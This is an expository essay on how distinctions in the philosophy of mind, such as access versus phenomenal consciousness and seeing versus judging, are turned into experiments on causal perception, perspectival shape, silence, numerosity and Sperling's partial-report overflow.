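# When a conceptual distinction in the philosophy of mind makes an experimental difference

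## What does it mean for a distinction to make an experimental difference?

Philosophers of mind spend much of their effort distinguishing concepts. They find two ideas under one ordinary word, such as "conscious", and then argue about whether those ideas pick out two things in the mind or one. Some of these arguments have led to experiments, while others have run for decades without anyone describing an experiment that would bear on them. The separation of heat from temperature in physics is a well-known example of a distinction that proved useful.

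A group of investigators in seventeenth-century Florence used a single term, roughly "degree of heat", for both temperature and heat. They measured it by whether a source melted paraffin or by how much ice it melted in a given time. Ned Block (1995) recounts in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* that source A came out hotter than B by the paraffin test, but B came out hotter than A by the ice test. For example, a one-gram steel needle at 600°C melts paraffin, and ten litres of water at 40°C do not. Yet the water, cooling to freezing point, gives up enough heat to melt about five kilograms of ice, while the needle melts about one gram. Nobody can settle which is "really" hotter while one word covers both quantities.

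When you add more of a substance at the same temperature, the total heat increases but the temperature doesn't change. Once investigators distinguished the two, they could ask how one varies with the other, which they could not do with a single concept of "degree of heat". The historical chapter *After chemistry and electricity, heat* reports that the chemist Joseph Black asked this question in 1760 and recognised that different substances need different amounts of heat to warm by one degree. Mercury, for example, needs about a thirtieth as much as the same weight of water.

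Conceptual refinement means splitting one concept into two or sharpening a concept's boundary. A refinement makes an experimental difference when the two sides of a dispute about it assign different probabilities to some possible result. The definition refers to a dispute because a distinction alone is not a claim about the world. Someone who separates two concepts usually goes on to claim that, in some actual case, one of the things the concepts refer to occurs without the other. An opponent replies that the two are the same thing, or that they always occur together.

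A good distinction often makes no practical difference. Block remarked in an interview with Neil Manson that people who ask for more beer have no reason to decide whether they want more weight, more mass or more volume. In zero gravity, the difference between weight and the other two could matter a lot. Much of the skill in turning a distinction into an experiment lies in finding unusual circumstances, like the needle and the tub, in which two things that normally occur together are separated.

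### Experience, access and content

Block thinks that the word "consciousness" covers more than one concept, as "degree of heat" once did. One of these concepts is phenomenal consciousness, which is experience, or what it is like to be in a mental state. Seeing red, hearing a trombone and having a toothache are phenomenally conscious states. Block admits that he has no non-circular definition, and offers synonyms and examples instead.

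Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. In an example from Berger's *Kinds of Consciousness*, a friend asks for the salt, and your hearing of the request is access conscious because you can think about it, answer it and pass the salt. Block's 1995 definition required only that the information be poised for such uses. His revised definition, in *Concepts of Consciousness*, requires that the brain actually broadcast the information, because experience is something happening now rather than a mere readiness. Block considers reportability the least important mark of access, but grants that it is often the best practical guide. Experimenters rely heavily on reports, which causes problems later.

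Experience and access ordinarily go together, so Block uses imagined cases to separate them. In one, someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. This person may have experienced the noise all along, though it became available for thought only at noon. The reverse case builds on blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet guess well above chance whether an X or an O has appeared there. A "superblindsight" patient would learn to guess unprompted and would simply know that an X was there without any visual experience of it, and so would have access without experience. Block finds it striking that there seem to be no such patients, though the interview with Manson mentions a possible exception, a man who said he was blind and could read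 words projected to a surviving island of visual cortex while denying that he saw them.

Mental content is what a mental state is about, or how it represents things as being. A thought, a hope and a doubt can all have the content that grass is green. Experiences have content too. Hearing a sound as coming from the left represents the world differently from hearing it as coming from the right, and Block notes that the two experiences also feel different. This makes content hard to separate cleanly from phenomenal consciousness, although the two are defined differently. Philosophers also draw distinctions about content itself, asking whether it depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and whether the mind encodes it more like a picture or a sentence.

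### The pragmatist test and the realist reply

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Charles Sanders Peirce proposed a way to tell real distinctions from empty ones. He held that our conception of a thing consists entirely of our conception of its effects, so every real difference in meaning comes down to "a possible difference of practice". He argued that if Catholics and Protestants agree about all the sensible effects of the bread and wine at communion, now and hereafter, they are foolish to think they disagree about what the bread and wine are.

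William James, in *What Pragmatism Means* (1907), turned this into a general method for disputes in metaphysics. He proposed asking what difference it would make to anyone if one view rather than the other were true, and dropping the dispute if nobody could find one. He borrowed an illustration from the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald. Chemists had long argued over whether compounds called tautomers had a hydrogen atom oscillating inside each molecule or were unstable mixtures of two substances. Ostwald held that no experimental fact could come out differently on the two views, so the quarrel was as unreal as one over whether a brownie or an elf makes dough rise.

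The illustration turned out to be wrong. In 1911 the chemist Ludwig Knorr, working at low temperature, isolated two separate forms of ethyl acetoacetate, one of the standard examples. For that compound, at least, the distinction had made an experimental difference all along, and the two sides were right to keep arguing. Ostwald had assumed that no test was possible because nobody had thought of one.

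Peirce's 1878 paper describes a diamond that forms inside a cushion of cotton and burns up before anyone touches it. Peirce argued then that calling the diamond soft would involve no falsehood, since a hard thing and a soft thing do not differ until someone puts them to the test. About twenty years later he took this back, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* explains. On his later view, the meaning of "hard" lies in what would happen if someone rubbed the diamond, whether or not anyone does. This version of the test for a distinction requires only a difference under some possible circumstances, which is much weaker than requiring an experiment that somebody can now perform.

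Block goes further and objects to defining things by their evidence at all. Bertrand Russell suggested that the world might have sprung up five minutes ago, complete with fossils and memories. We could rule this out by stipulating that "there were dinosaurs" just means "there are dinosaur signs now", but Block considers that a foolish overreaction. Dinosaurs are distinct from their traces, even if the traces are our only evidence of them. Block thinks experience is likewise distinct from the reports and behaviour by which we detect it.

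A distinction can also be useful before anyone tests it, because it can expose a bad argument. Several writers had argued, roughly, that the function of consciousness must be to make information usable in reasoning and deliberate action, because blindsight patients lack consciousness of what is in the blind field and cannot use the information there in those ways. But these patients lack both experience and access. Access makes information usable almost by definition, and the writers attributed the same function to experience without distinguishing the two. Experience may still have this function, but patients who lack both are the wrong people to study to find out.

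In *Concepts and Definitions of Consciousness*, Rosenthal and Weisberg are more critical of concepts that are detached from evidence. They call a concept of consciousness "inscrutable" if it entails that nobody can explain consciousness in other terms, and they consider Block's concept of phenomenal consciousness inscrutable. They think better concepts are justified partly by the experimental predictions they generate. Block would answer that we all have evidence of our own experience. For example, you can still tell a few degrees of light and dark with your eyes shut, and there is something it is like to do so. Rosenthal and Weisberg reply that introspection is a limited and disputed source of evidence.

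But their complaint seems to bear more on explanation than on testing. A researcher can predict that people experience more than they can access, a claim known as overflow, without knowing why a certain brain process comes with experience. Whether the prediction could be shown false depends on how researchers measure experience, and a concept that points only to itself doesn't help them measure it.

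### When only the word is in dispute

Some disagreements make no experimental difference because the parties agree about everything except the meaning of a word. In James's example, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel clinging to the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them, and a group of campers argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then at its right side, behind it and at its left. Once the campers distinguished these two senses, they had nothing left to argue about.

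In *Verbal Disputes*, David Chalmers counts a dispute as verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. This can be hard to judge directly because people often cannot define their own terms, so Chalmers proposes a method of elimination. The parties stop using the suspect word and look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about. That disagreement must be part of the original dispute and must not itself be merely verbal. If they find such a sentence, the original dispute had some substance; if they cannot, it was probably verbal.

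Chalmers has a variant for questions of the form "What is X?" Suppose one philosopher defines freedom as the ability to do what one wants, and another defines it as the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. The variant replaces the word "freedom" with "freedom-1" for the first ability and "freedom-2" for the second. If the two philosophers still disagree about, for example, whether moral responsibility requires freedom-2, they have a real dispute with a clearer subject. If they agree about what follows from each kind of freedom, they were arguing over what the word "freedom" should mean.

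In the drill case, two people may disagree about whether the talker was conscious of the noise before noon. To test whether their dispute is only verbal, they can try to restate it without the words "conscious" and "aware". They may agree that the talker's ears and brain registered the noise, and that the talker could not have used the information until noon. If they also agree about everything else, they were disagreeing only about a word. But one may insist that the drill sounded some way to the talker all along, and the other may deny it. Is that a further disagreement, or is "sounded some way" just a substitute for "conscious"?

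Chalmers acknowledges this difficulty and calls it vocabulary exhaustion. If a language's only moral word were "good", its speakers could not restate a moral dispute after banning the word, even though the dispute might be substantive. Chalmers expects such exceptions to be rare in English and to involve only especially primitive concepts. Phenomenal consciousness is an obvious candidate, since Block admits that one can only point to it. So the method works well on most of the vocabulary of the mind but is least decisive on "consciousness", which causes the most trouble. Vermeulen (2018), in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, criticizes the method on other grounds, arguing that accounts like this one, which look to the meaning of the disputed sentence, miss some of the merely verbal disputes that can arise in philosophy.

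Being verbal and being untestable are separate defects in a dispute. Chalmers mentions a dispute over whether the number of odd digits in the first 10<sup>100</sup> digits of pi is odd or even. The dispute is pointless, and no one is likely to count the digits, but both sides mean the same thing by "odd". So if we can't think of an experiment to settle a dispute, that doesn't show the dispute is about words.

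### What a distinction needs in order to predict something

Even a substantive distinction rarely yields a prediction by itself. The physicist Pierre Duhem made the general point in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). The theory that light consists of particles, together with Newtonian assumptions about how matter acts on them, implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found in 1850 that it travels more slowly in water. Duhem argued that this result counted against the theory and the assumptions taken together, and that logic alone could not determine which of them to give up. The philosopher W. V. Quine, in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), extended this to knowledge in general, arguing that a person can keep any statement, whatever the evidence, by revising enough of the others.

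The extra members of the bundle are auxiliary assumptions, and in the study of the mind many of them concern measurement. Block's discussion of blindsight openly relies on one, that patients are right when they say they see nothing. The psychologist Martha Farah relied on another when she criticised a model in which a system for phenomenal consciousness sits between the brain's specialised modules, such as those for faces or words, and its central system for reasoning and control. She argued that if this model were right, brain damage that caused the consciousness system to be bypassed should sometimes leave performance normal but without experience, and no patient is like that. Block accepted her claim about the patients but replied that her argument assumes phenomenal consciousness does no processing of its own. It might instead be like the water in a hydraulic computer, which we would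 not expect to run normally when dry.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one view over its rival. It is the probability of the result on the first view divided by its probability on the rival view, so a ratio of 1 means that the result favours neither. Multiplying the ratio by the odds you gave the first view before the experiment gives the odds you should give it afterwards.

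Take two views, A and B, and an auxiliary assumption that links them to an experiment. If the assumption holds, a certain result has probability 0.8 on A and 0.3 on B. The ratio is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and a person who began undecided should now give A a probability of about 73%. Now suppose that the assumption has an even chance of failing, and that if it fails the result has probability 0.5 on both views. The probabilities become averages:

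- On A: (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.65
- On B: (0.5 × 0.3) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40

The ratio falls to about 1.6, and the undecided person should move only to about 62% confidence. The views still differ experimentally, but doubt about the measurement makes that difference considerably smaller.

People also disagree about how likely the assumption is to hold. Someone who gives it a 90% chance gets a ratio of about 2.4 from the same result. Someone who gives it 10% gets about 1.1, and can reasonably leave their view almost unchanged. Both have done the arithmetic correctly and taken the data into account.

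Repeating the experiment can decide between A and B only if the assumption holds. Suppose the three probabilities are long-run rates over many independent trials. If the assumption holds, the observed rate will settle near 0.8 or near 0.3, depending on which view is true. If it fails, the rate will settle near 0.5 whichever view is true. The researchers will then have learned something about their method but nothing about A and B, and they will need a different experiment that relies on another assumption.

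Disputes in philosophy of mind fall into three groups under this scheme. In the best case, the two sides make different predictions from assumptions they both accept, so a result can persuade everyone. Quite often the predictions differ only given an assumption that one side rejects, and the argument shifts to that assumption, as it did between Farah and Block. For some distinctions, both sides may give every possible result the same probability, under any assumptions that either would accept. Certain formal arguments are meant to show that this is true of whole theories of consciousness.

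## How is a distinction between seeing and judging turned into an experiment?

Someone who looks out at a wet street sees that the road is shiny and judges that it has rained. Few people would dispute that, but philosophers disagree about many other cases. For example, when one billiard ball hits another, some think we see the first ball make the second one move, while others think we see only two movements and infer that one caused the other. People describe the collision the same way on either view, so their descriptions can't show which is right. For a long time the two sides relied mostly on introspection, which gave them different answers.

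*Philosophy of Perception in the Psychologist's Laboratory* (Morales and Firestone, 2023) reviews experiments designed specifically to test philosophical claims about perception. It includes only work that would have gone differently without the earlier philosophy. The oldest question it covers, from 1688, is whether a person born blind and later given sight could recognise a cube by eye.

Researchers first choose a marker, an effect that occurs in clear cases of perception and seems not to occur in clear cases of judgement. They then look for the marker in the disputed case. If they find it, they still have to rule out simpler explanations, such as participants habitually giving one answer or responding to a feature of the display that everyone agrees we can see. The method also relies on the auxiliary assumption that the marker is linked to perception.

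The most popular marker is adaptation, a change in how a stimulus looks or sounds after long exposure to another stimulus. After you stare at a waterfall for a while, stationary objects seem to drift upwards. Yousif and Clarke, in *Size adaptation*, describe a view on which adaptation is strictly perceptual, so that anyone who finds adaptation to a feature may conclude that we perceive that feature.

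But judgement also has contrast effects. For example, a mid-priced flat can seem cheap after a day of viewing expensive ones. So researchers usually want further evidence, and they most value evidence that the effect is tied to a position on the retina. Afterimages are tied to the retina in this way, which is why they move with your eyes, but opinions about house prices are not.

### Seeing one thing make another move

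David Hume argued that we only experience one event regularly following another, never one causing the other. In the mid-twentieth century the psychologist Albert Michotte studied displays in which a disc moves up to a second disc and stops, and the second disc immediately moves off. Viewers say the first disc launched the second. But they could be inferring this very quickly rather than seeing it, so the displays alone did not settle whether Hume was right.

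Rolfs, Dambacher and Cavanagh (2013), in *Visual Adaptation of the Perception of Causality*, used adaptation to address the problem. Their ambiguous events showed a first disc stopping when it partly covered a second. People usually report a launch when there is little overlap, but when the overlap is complete they usually report a "pass", in which one disc seems to glide over another that stays still. Participants classified events with various amounts of overlap, watched a long stream of clear launches, and then classified the ambiguous events again, this time reporting more passes. The effect was specific to position on the retina, so it moved with participants' eyes. Morales and Firestone know of no process of judgement that works this way.

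In Medical Xpress's 2013 announcement of the study, a researcher said the finding "ends a long-standing debate". It certainly made a response habit a less likely explanation. Kominsky and Wenig (2025) point out in *Causal Perception(s)* that people who have just grown used to answering "launch", and now lean towards "pass", should do so wherever the discs appear. They and some earlier researchers did find a weaker effect away from the adapted position, and they allow that this part may be response bias. Van Zantwijk, Rolfs and Ohl (2026), in *The Spatial Specificity and Recovery from Visual Adaptation in Causality Perception*, found that the effect disappeared when the adapting and test events were only three degrees of visual angle apart, roughly the width of two fingers at arm's length.

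The more serious objection is that participants may have adapted to low-level cues, such as a pattern of movement and stopping, rather than to causation. Ohl and Rolfs, in *Visual routines for detecting causal interactions are tuned to motion direction*, used a control called a slip. In a slip, the first disc passes over the second and stops on its far side, and then the second disc moves. A slip has the same discs, speeds, directions and two starts of movement as a launch, but the two movements look unrelated.

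Eight observers watched 320 adapting events before each block of trials, and 16 more before each later trial. The researchers measured the overlap at which an observer was equally likely to report a launch or a pass:

| What observers had watched | Overlap at which launch and pass were equally likely |
|---|---|
| Nothing (before adaptation) | 60% |
| Launches in the same direction as the test | 40% |
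| Launches in the opposite direction | 55% |
| Slips in the same direction | 55% |
| Slips in the opposite direction | 61% |

An event with 50% overlap would therefore usually look like a launch before adaptation, and usually like a pass after a few hundred launches in the same direction. Adapting to slips had a much smaller effect. So the movements alone do not explain the result, and the arrangement that makes an event look causal seems to matter.

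But the table also shows that adapting to launches in one direction, left or right, had little effect on launches in the other. This is puzzling if the observers adapted to causation as such, because launches in both directions are equally causal. Differences in speed did not limit the effect in this way, and differences in the discs' colours did so only a little. Whatever adapts is therefore more general than a particular film clip but much more specific than the concept of a cause.

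Kominsky and Wenig tested which features of a launch the adaptation effect requires by removing them one at a time. In one display another object stood between the two discs, so they never touched. In another the second disc shattered, and in a third it stayed still and changed from black to white. They tested twenty people in each condition and compared the rise in "pass" reports at the adapted position on the retina with the rise elsewhere. The difference was about 7 percentage points for ordinary launches, 10 for the display with the intermediate object, 5 for shattering and 6 for the colour change. All of these events produced the effect, so it does not require direct contact, an intact second disc or movement of the second disc.

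In entraining, the first disc hits the second and the two travel on together, which people readily call causal. Yet an earlier study by Kominsky and Scholl found that watching entraining did not change how people classified launches and passes, which rules out adaptation to causality in general. Kominsky and Wenig then made a new series of events running from a launch to a push. People reported more launches in this series after watching entraining, but not after watching a single disc move continuously. Kominsky and Wenig conclude that vision has at least two categories of causal event, each picked out by its own combination of features.

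Critics have other evidence. In *An object-centered aftereffect of a latent material property*, Arnold, Petrie and colleagues (2015) used a related display and argued that people had adapted to how squishy an object looked, and that the aftereffect was tied to the object, not to a place on the retina. A finding from Rolfs's own group seems to me more awkward, because it separates adaptation from the impression of causality. A second event nearby can make an ambiguous pair of discs look like a launch. In *Causal Illusions*, Sommer, Rolfs and Ohl used these illusory launches as adapting events. People had the impression of a collision, but only real launches produced the aftereffect, so the adaptation depended on the timing and positions of the discs.

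One can still say that causation is visible and that the illusion arises at a later stage of vision than the adaptation, but then adaptation marks only the earlier stage, and the later one needs another marker. Kominsky and Wenig suggest that vision detects features that go with causation but does not by itself supply the causal content that supports inference. A follower of Hume could accept much of this, holding that the visual system sorts collisions from other sequences very early but that the idea that one disc *made* the other move comes from somewhere else.

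### The tilted coin

A round coin tilted away from you projects an ellipse, which is called its perspectival shape. John Locke thought sight gives us the flat projected shape and judgement supplies the solid object. Eric Schwitzgebel, looking at a penny, reported that it seemed to him "not elliptical at all, in any sense". Others think we experience both the round shape and the elliptical one. Those who think the perspectival shape is part of visual experience are called perspectivalists.

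Jorge Morales, Axel Bax and Chaz Firestone (2020) used visual search rather than adaptation. Visual search measures how quickly people find a target among other objects. A red book is harder to find among orange books than among green ones, because red and orange look alike. If a tilted circle looks elliptical in some sense, it should slow the search for a real ellipse.

Participants saw two coins on numbered pedestals, one elliptical and one circular, and pressed a key to say where the ellipse was. The ellipse always faced them, while the circle either faced them too or was tilted so that its projection matched the ellipse. People were about 97% accurate and typically took between 500 and 550 milliseconds, but they were slower when the circle was tilted. Published discussions report a slowing of 50 milliseconds in the first experiment and around 70 in the experiments more generally.

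Morales, in *Philosophy of Perception in the Laboratory*, describes eight further experiments with the same outcome. Some controlled for size and rotation, others used moving objects or replaced ellipses and circles with trapezoids and squares, and one showed participants solid laser-cut coins. In another, people had to look at the coins for a full second before learning which key to press. That is plenty of time to work out the coins' real shapes, but the slowing persisted, though it fell to 16 milliseconds.

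Johannes Burge and Tyler Burge (2022) object that vision science does not need perspectival shape as an additional thing we perceive. On the standard account, the visual system uses the retinal image, which is elliptical when a round plate is tilted, to work out an object's real shape and slant, and those are what we perceive. They do not deny that a tilted plate appears elliptical in one sense, and they think few vision scientists would. They argue that the experiments fail to show that people perceive an additional shape, and that the paper reporting them misdescribes the science it proposes to revise.

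Morales and Firestone replied with an analogy to colour search. Red squares are harder to find among red triangles than among blue ones, and the usual explanation is that red squares and red triangles share an aspect of their appearance. They reasoned that the same is true of a tilted circle and an upright ellipse. Tony Cheng and two colleagues replied differently, arguing that perspectival shapes are relations between an object and a viewpoint. A tilted coin really does have an elliptical outline from the viewer's position, so seeing that outline need not mean seeing one's own retinal image.

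The philosopher Mohan Matthen offered a similar alternative in the discussion of Morales's post. He suggested that a circle seen from an angle may look more like a head-on ellipse than a head-on circle does, a description that doesn't mention projections. Morales largely agreed, saying that the experiments show a similarity in how the mind represents the two coins but not what that similarity consists in. This claim is more modest than "we see an ellipse", and many of the Burges' objections don't apply to it.

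The objection that the similarity may be unconscious still applies. Henke and Weksler (2023), in *(Un)conscious Perspectival Shape and Attention Guidance in Visual Search*, start from a common model of search. Before attention settles on any one object, the visual system quickly picks out likely targets, using simple features of whatever the person is looking for. Someone looking for an ellipse might be guided towards anything with an elliptical projection. A tilted circle would then be a candidate, but a face-on circle would not. Checking the extra candidate would slow the search whether or not the person experiences the projected shape.

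They have good evidence that such guidance can be unconscious. In experiments by Ansorge and Neumann (2005), a second display followed a brief cue so closely that people did not consciously see the cue. The cue still changed their search times by about 70 milliseconds, but only when it resembled what they were looking for. This also answers Morales's suggestion that the coin effect was too large and robust to be unconscious. They also have direct evidence that search times can differ even when items look equally similar. Lindsey and colleagues (2010) found that people picked out a pale red item among red and white ones much faster than the equivalent item in other colours, although people rated every pale colour as equally similar to its strong version.

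On the one-second delay, Henke and Weksler reply that the coins stayed in view, so early visual processing could keep producing the same interference. They also find the result odd, since people had presumably found the ellipse in the first half-second and were only waiting to learn which key to press.

I think Henke and Weksler are right about the main point. Both sides of the dispute about experience can expect the slowing, so its likelihood ratio on that question is fairly close to 1. The experiments are evidence against the view that nothing in the visual system beyond the retina represents the projected shape, but Henke and Weksler doubt that anyone holds that view. They suggest a better test, in which tilted coins are presented so that people do not consciously see them. If the coins no longer distract people but other unconscious stimuli still do, perspectivalists will have better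 evidence than they have now.

### Hearing silence

Brian O'Shaughnessy thought that when music stops, we stop hearing and conclude that it is quiet, rather than hearing the silence. He held more generally that there are no perceptions of "negative objects". Jean-Paul Sartre took something like the opposite view about sight. When he arrived at a café to meet Pierre, he thought he could see that Pierre was not there.

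Rui Zhe Goh, Ian Phillips and Chaz Firestone first tested visible absences, with an illusion of duration. People judge one continuous stimulus to last longer than two shorter ones with the same total length. Morales and Firestone report that the illusion also occurs with disappearances, so that one long disappearance of an object seems longer than two short ones. Morales and Firestone also ran their own experiment, using drawings of things with a missing part, such as a butterfly without one wing. People responded faster to a small probe where the wing should have been than to a probe in equally empty space elsewhere. This shows that absences affect attention, but people know that butterflies have matching wings, and knowledge can direct attention too.

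In *The Perception of Silence*, Goh, Phillips and Firestone (2023) applied the substitution to hearing by replacing the sounds in familiar illusions with silences. Participants listened to background noise that sometimes cut out. In one test, they judged a single continuous silence to be longer than two short silences that added up to the same length, as people do with sounds. In another, a silence that differed from the ones before it seemed to last longer, as an odd sound in a series does. Silences also produced a third illusion, in which events distort the apparent timing of things around them. Across seven experiments, silences produced the same distortions as sounds, and the researchers concluded that people truly hear silence.

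The argument is that these illusions come from the way hearing divides time into events. If silences cause them, then hearing must treat silences as events, and not merely as stretches with nothing to process. This counts against the simplest version of the opposing view, on which a person just reasons "I can't hear anything, so it must be quiet." Someone reasoning that way has no obvious reason to find one silence longer than two silences with the same total length.

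But the same illusion occurs in vision, so it may come from a general mechanism for timing events, which takes start and stop signals from any sense that supplies them. Someone who thinks that we hear only sounds can agree that we hear a noise stop and start again. A general timer could run between those two moments and treat the interval as one event or two, without the person hearing silence. The illusion would then show very little about what people hear, because it would come from how they time events.

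The two explanations can probably be separated. A marker found only in hearing would be much stronger evidence than an illusion that vision shares. Researchers can also easily check for guesswork, as van Buren and Scholl (2025) did for judgements about the force of collisions. They gave people written descriptions of the displays, and the readers produced the same pattern of answers as people who had watched. Researchers could do the same with descriptions of silences. If readers expected one long silence to seem longer, the illusion could be explained without appealing to hearing.

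### Seeing how many

Gilbert Ryle put a puzzle about a speckled hen to his fellow philosopher A. J. Ayer. You can see every speckle on the hen, yet you do not see how many there are. The puzzle seems hard if an impression of the whole comes entirely from impressions of the parts, but easier if the mind processes individual items and overall quantities separately.

David Burr and John Ross (2008) had the hen in mind when they looked for adaptation to number. Participants stared at a large number of dots, up to 400, and then compared a test patch in the same place with a patch of 30 dots elsewhere. Without adaptation, they compared the two quite accurately. After they had stared at 400 dots, the test patch had to contain about three times as many dots as the other patch for the two to look equally numerous. Burr and Ross found it strange that the test patch looks less numerous even though no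 particular dot seems to have gone missing.

Researchers agree that this happens but disagree about what has adapted. Yousif, Clarke and Brannon, in *Do humans visually adapt to number, or just itemhood?*, proposed that people adapt to the items in a display rather than to their number. They developed this in *Number adaptation* (2024) as the "old news" hypothesis. Vision tends to filter out whatever has not changed, so a new dot that appears where an old one has just been may register only weakly, making the patch seem to have fewer dots.

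This distinction has experimental consequences because the two hypotheses make different predictions about displays that are easy to produce. If people adapt to exactly as many dots as they will see in the test, adaptation to number predicts no change, while the old news hypothesis predicts that the test will look less numerous. If they adapt to very few dots, adaptation to number predicts that a moderate patch will look *more* numerous, but filtering out old items gives no reason to expect that. Yousif and colleagues ran eight preregistered experiments and reported that the results consistently favoured old news.

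The responses were mixed. Frank Durgin, in *Refreshing The Conversation About Adaptation And Perceived Numerosity* (2025), ran two new experiments and confirmed the critics' prediction for equal numbers of dots. But he doubted that the explanation could involve specific dots, because adaptation builds up over time, and he thinks most of the effect is adaptation to density, the number of dots in a given area. Burr, Anobile and Arrighi (2025), in a reply also called *Number adaptation*, argued that the effects of old news are too small to explain the data. They concluded that number adaptation exists, though researchers do not fully understand it.

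Much now depends on whether sparse displays really make later ones look more numerous. Burr and Ross reported this in 2008, but for only two observers, and the effect is weaker than the one from dense displays. Burr (2026), in *Is number a primary perceptual attribute?*, cites several successful replications since then, along with new work that measures people's confidence in their answers. The reasoning is that people are least confident when two patches look equal, so if adaptation changes how the patches look, the point of lowest confidence should shift along with the point of equality. If people were merely in the habit of answering "fewer", the point of lowest confidence would stay where it was. Burr also cites brain imaging studies and cells in the monkey brain that respond to particular numbers.

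If the increase after sparse displays is real, filtering cannot be the whole explanation. But the increase would not establish adaptation to number, because fewer dots in the same area are also less dense, so adaptation to density predicts it too.

The answer affects the puzzle of Ryle's hen. Jessie Munton (2021) used Burr and Ross's result to argue that overall impressions do not derive from impressions of individuals, which would remove the puzzle. Her argument would probably still hold if people turned out to adapt to density, since density is also a property of the whole patch. But on the old news hypothesis, the patch looks less numerous because individual dots register weakly. The overall impression would then derive from impressions of individuals, and the puzzle would return.

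### How far can the markers be trusted?

In all of these experiments, researchers observe the marker and infer perception from it. Suppose 90% of the features we perceive show adaptation, and 10% of the features we merely judge show something researchers would mistake for it. Finding adaptation then favours perception by a likelihood ratio of 9. If the second figure is 30%, the ratio falls to 3. The second figure is hard to estimate because it requires a list of features that everybody agrees we judge and do not perceive, and disagreement about such cases started the argument.

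Imagination makes the estimate harder. Winawer, Huk and Boroditsky (2010) asked people to imagine motion in one direction and then tested them with faint moving dots. People tended to see the dots as moving in the opposite direction, as they do after watching real motion. In one of the experiments, 30 participants imagined motion towards or away from a centre, then waited 1, 4 or 13 seconds before the test. The participants had adapted to motion they had only imagined. One natural reading is that imagery uses the same mechanisms as vision, in which case adaptation is still a marker of those mechanisms. But a feature could then show adaptation because people imagine it. This may be true of the tilted coin's elliptical outline, which Robert Briscoe has suggested people notice by imagining a flat shape that would exactly cover the coin.

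Failing to find a marker is even weaker evidence. Entraining seemed not to cause adaptation until Kominsky and Wenig built a series of events that could reveal it. Nobody has yet devised an ambiguous version of the shattering event, so researchers cannot test whether launches change how shattering looks.

Several markers are better evidence than one, provided they would not all fail for the same reason. Launching has the best support by this standard. Besides the aftereffect and its tie to the retina, Kominsky and Wenig cite evidence that infants distinguish launches from non-causal events by six months, that launches reach awareness sooner than non-causal events, and that nearby events influence the impression only within about 90 milliseconds. An inference might pass one of these tests but would be unlikely to pass them all. The case for the tilted coin rests almost entirely on search times,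 and the case for silence on illusions of duration.

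## Do we experience more than we can report?

Block's imagined cases of the unnoticed drill and the superblindsight patient show at most that experience and access are different concepts. Overflow is the claim that actual people experience more at a given moment than they can access. Suppose you glance at a full bookshelf and look away. You seem to have seen every spine, but you can name only a few titles. You may have seen the others distinctly and lost the details before you could use them, or you may never have seen them distinctly and be wrong about how much you saw.

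Theories of consciousness disagree about whether experience exceeds, or "overflows", what we can access. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), content is conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the brain can broadcast only a few items at once, so experience could not overflow access. Overflow is also awkward for higher-order theories, on which a state is conscious only if the subject represents being in it. In *Consciousness doesn't overflow cognition*, Brown (2014) calls Block's argument an important challenge to higher-order theories.

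### Sperling's letters and Block's inference

In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling flashed grids of letters, such as three rows of four, for 50 milliseconds. People said they could see all or almost all of the letters, but they could name only about four. Sperling then tried a method called partial report. Just after the grid vanished, he played a high, medium or low tone to tell people whether to report the top, middle or bottom row. They could now name about three of the four letters in whichever row he chose.

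People did not know which row they would have to report until the letters had gone, so the tone works like an exam on one randomly chosen chapter of a book. A student who gets three-quarters of the questions right has probably learned about three-quarters of the book. By the same reasoning, about nine of the twelve letters were still available when the tone sounded. Psychologists call the store that held them iconic memory. It is large but fades within a few hundred milliseconds. We use working memory, a much smaller store that holds about four items, for reporting and reasoning.

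In 2007 Block used these results to argue for overflow in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*. His inference runs roughly as follows:

1. People say that they see all or almost all of the letters.
2. They can report almost any row if the tone comes soon enough, so detailed information about almost all the letters outlasts the grid. This fits what they say.
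3. Working memory, which supplies their reports, holds only about four items.
4. So people experience more specific letter shapes than they can access.

Sperling measured information, not experience. Block infers one from the other by accepting what people say they experienced, though he says he would stop doing so if there were evidence against their reports. Most of the later debate is about this inference.

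Block's claim had also become more modest since the 1990s, when he said that Sperling's experiment directly showed experiences that are not cognitively accessible. But any letter is accessible if the tone picks it out, and people know they saw a grid of letters. By 2007 he argued only that experience has a larger capacity than working memory, and that the two therefore depend on at least partly different brain mechanisms.

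### Rectangles that last for seconds

Iconic memory is so brief that one might suspect it is just an afterimage. Block therefore relies heavily on later work with longer delays. Landman and colleagues (2003) showed people eight rectangles for half a second, then a blank screen, then eight rectangles again. A line pointed to one rectangle, and people had to say whether that rectangle's orientation had changed.

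The researchers turned the answers into a capacity, the number of rectangles a person was keeping track of, using a standard correction for guessing. If someone retains *K* out of *N* rectangles, they know the answer for the indicated one with probability *K*/*N*, and otherwise they guess. Guesses of "changed" are equally common whether or not there was a change, so subtracting the rate of false alarms from the rate of correct detections removes them:

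*K* = *N* × (detections − false alarms)

Someone who reports 70% of real changes and also reports a change in 20% of trials without one has a capacity of 8 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 4.

When the line appeared with the second set of rectangles, people's capacity was indeed about four. When it appeared during the blank interval, up to 1.5 seconds after the first set had gone, capacity was between six and seven. People did just as well when either size or orientation could change as when only size could, which suggests that they had kept whole rectangles rather than a single feature of each.

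Sligte and colleagues (2008) used up to 32 figures and found that practised observers could keep the extra information for as long as four seconds. Capacity was about 16 figures when the cue came late in the blank interval, but it dropped to a little over four once the second display appeared.

They also had evidence that the store lasting for seconds is probably in the cortex rather than the eye. Black-and-white figures leave a stronger afterimage than red and grey ones of equal brightness, and people at first retained more of them. A flash of light straight after the display removed this advantage, but a flash a second later made no difference. A patterned image shown a second after the display cut capacity to the level of working memory.

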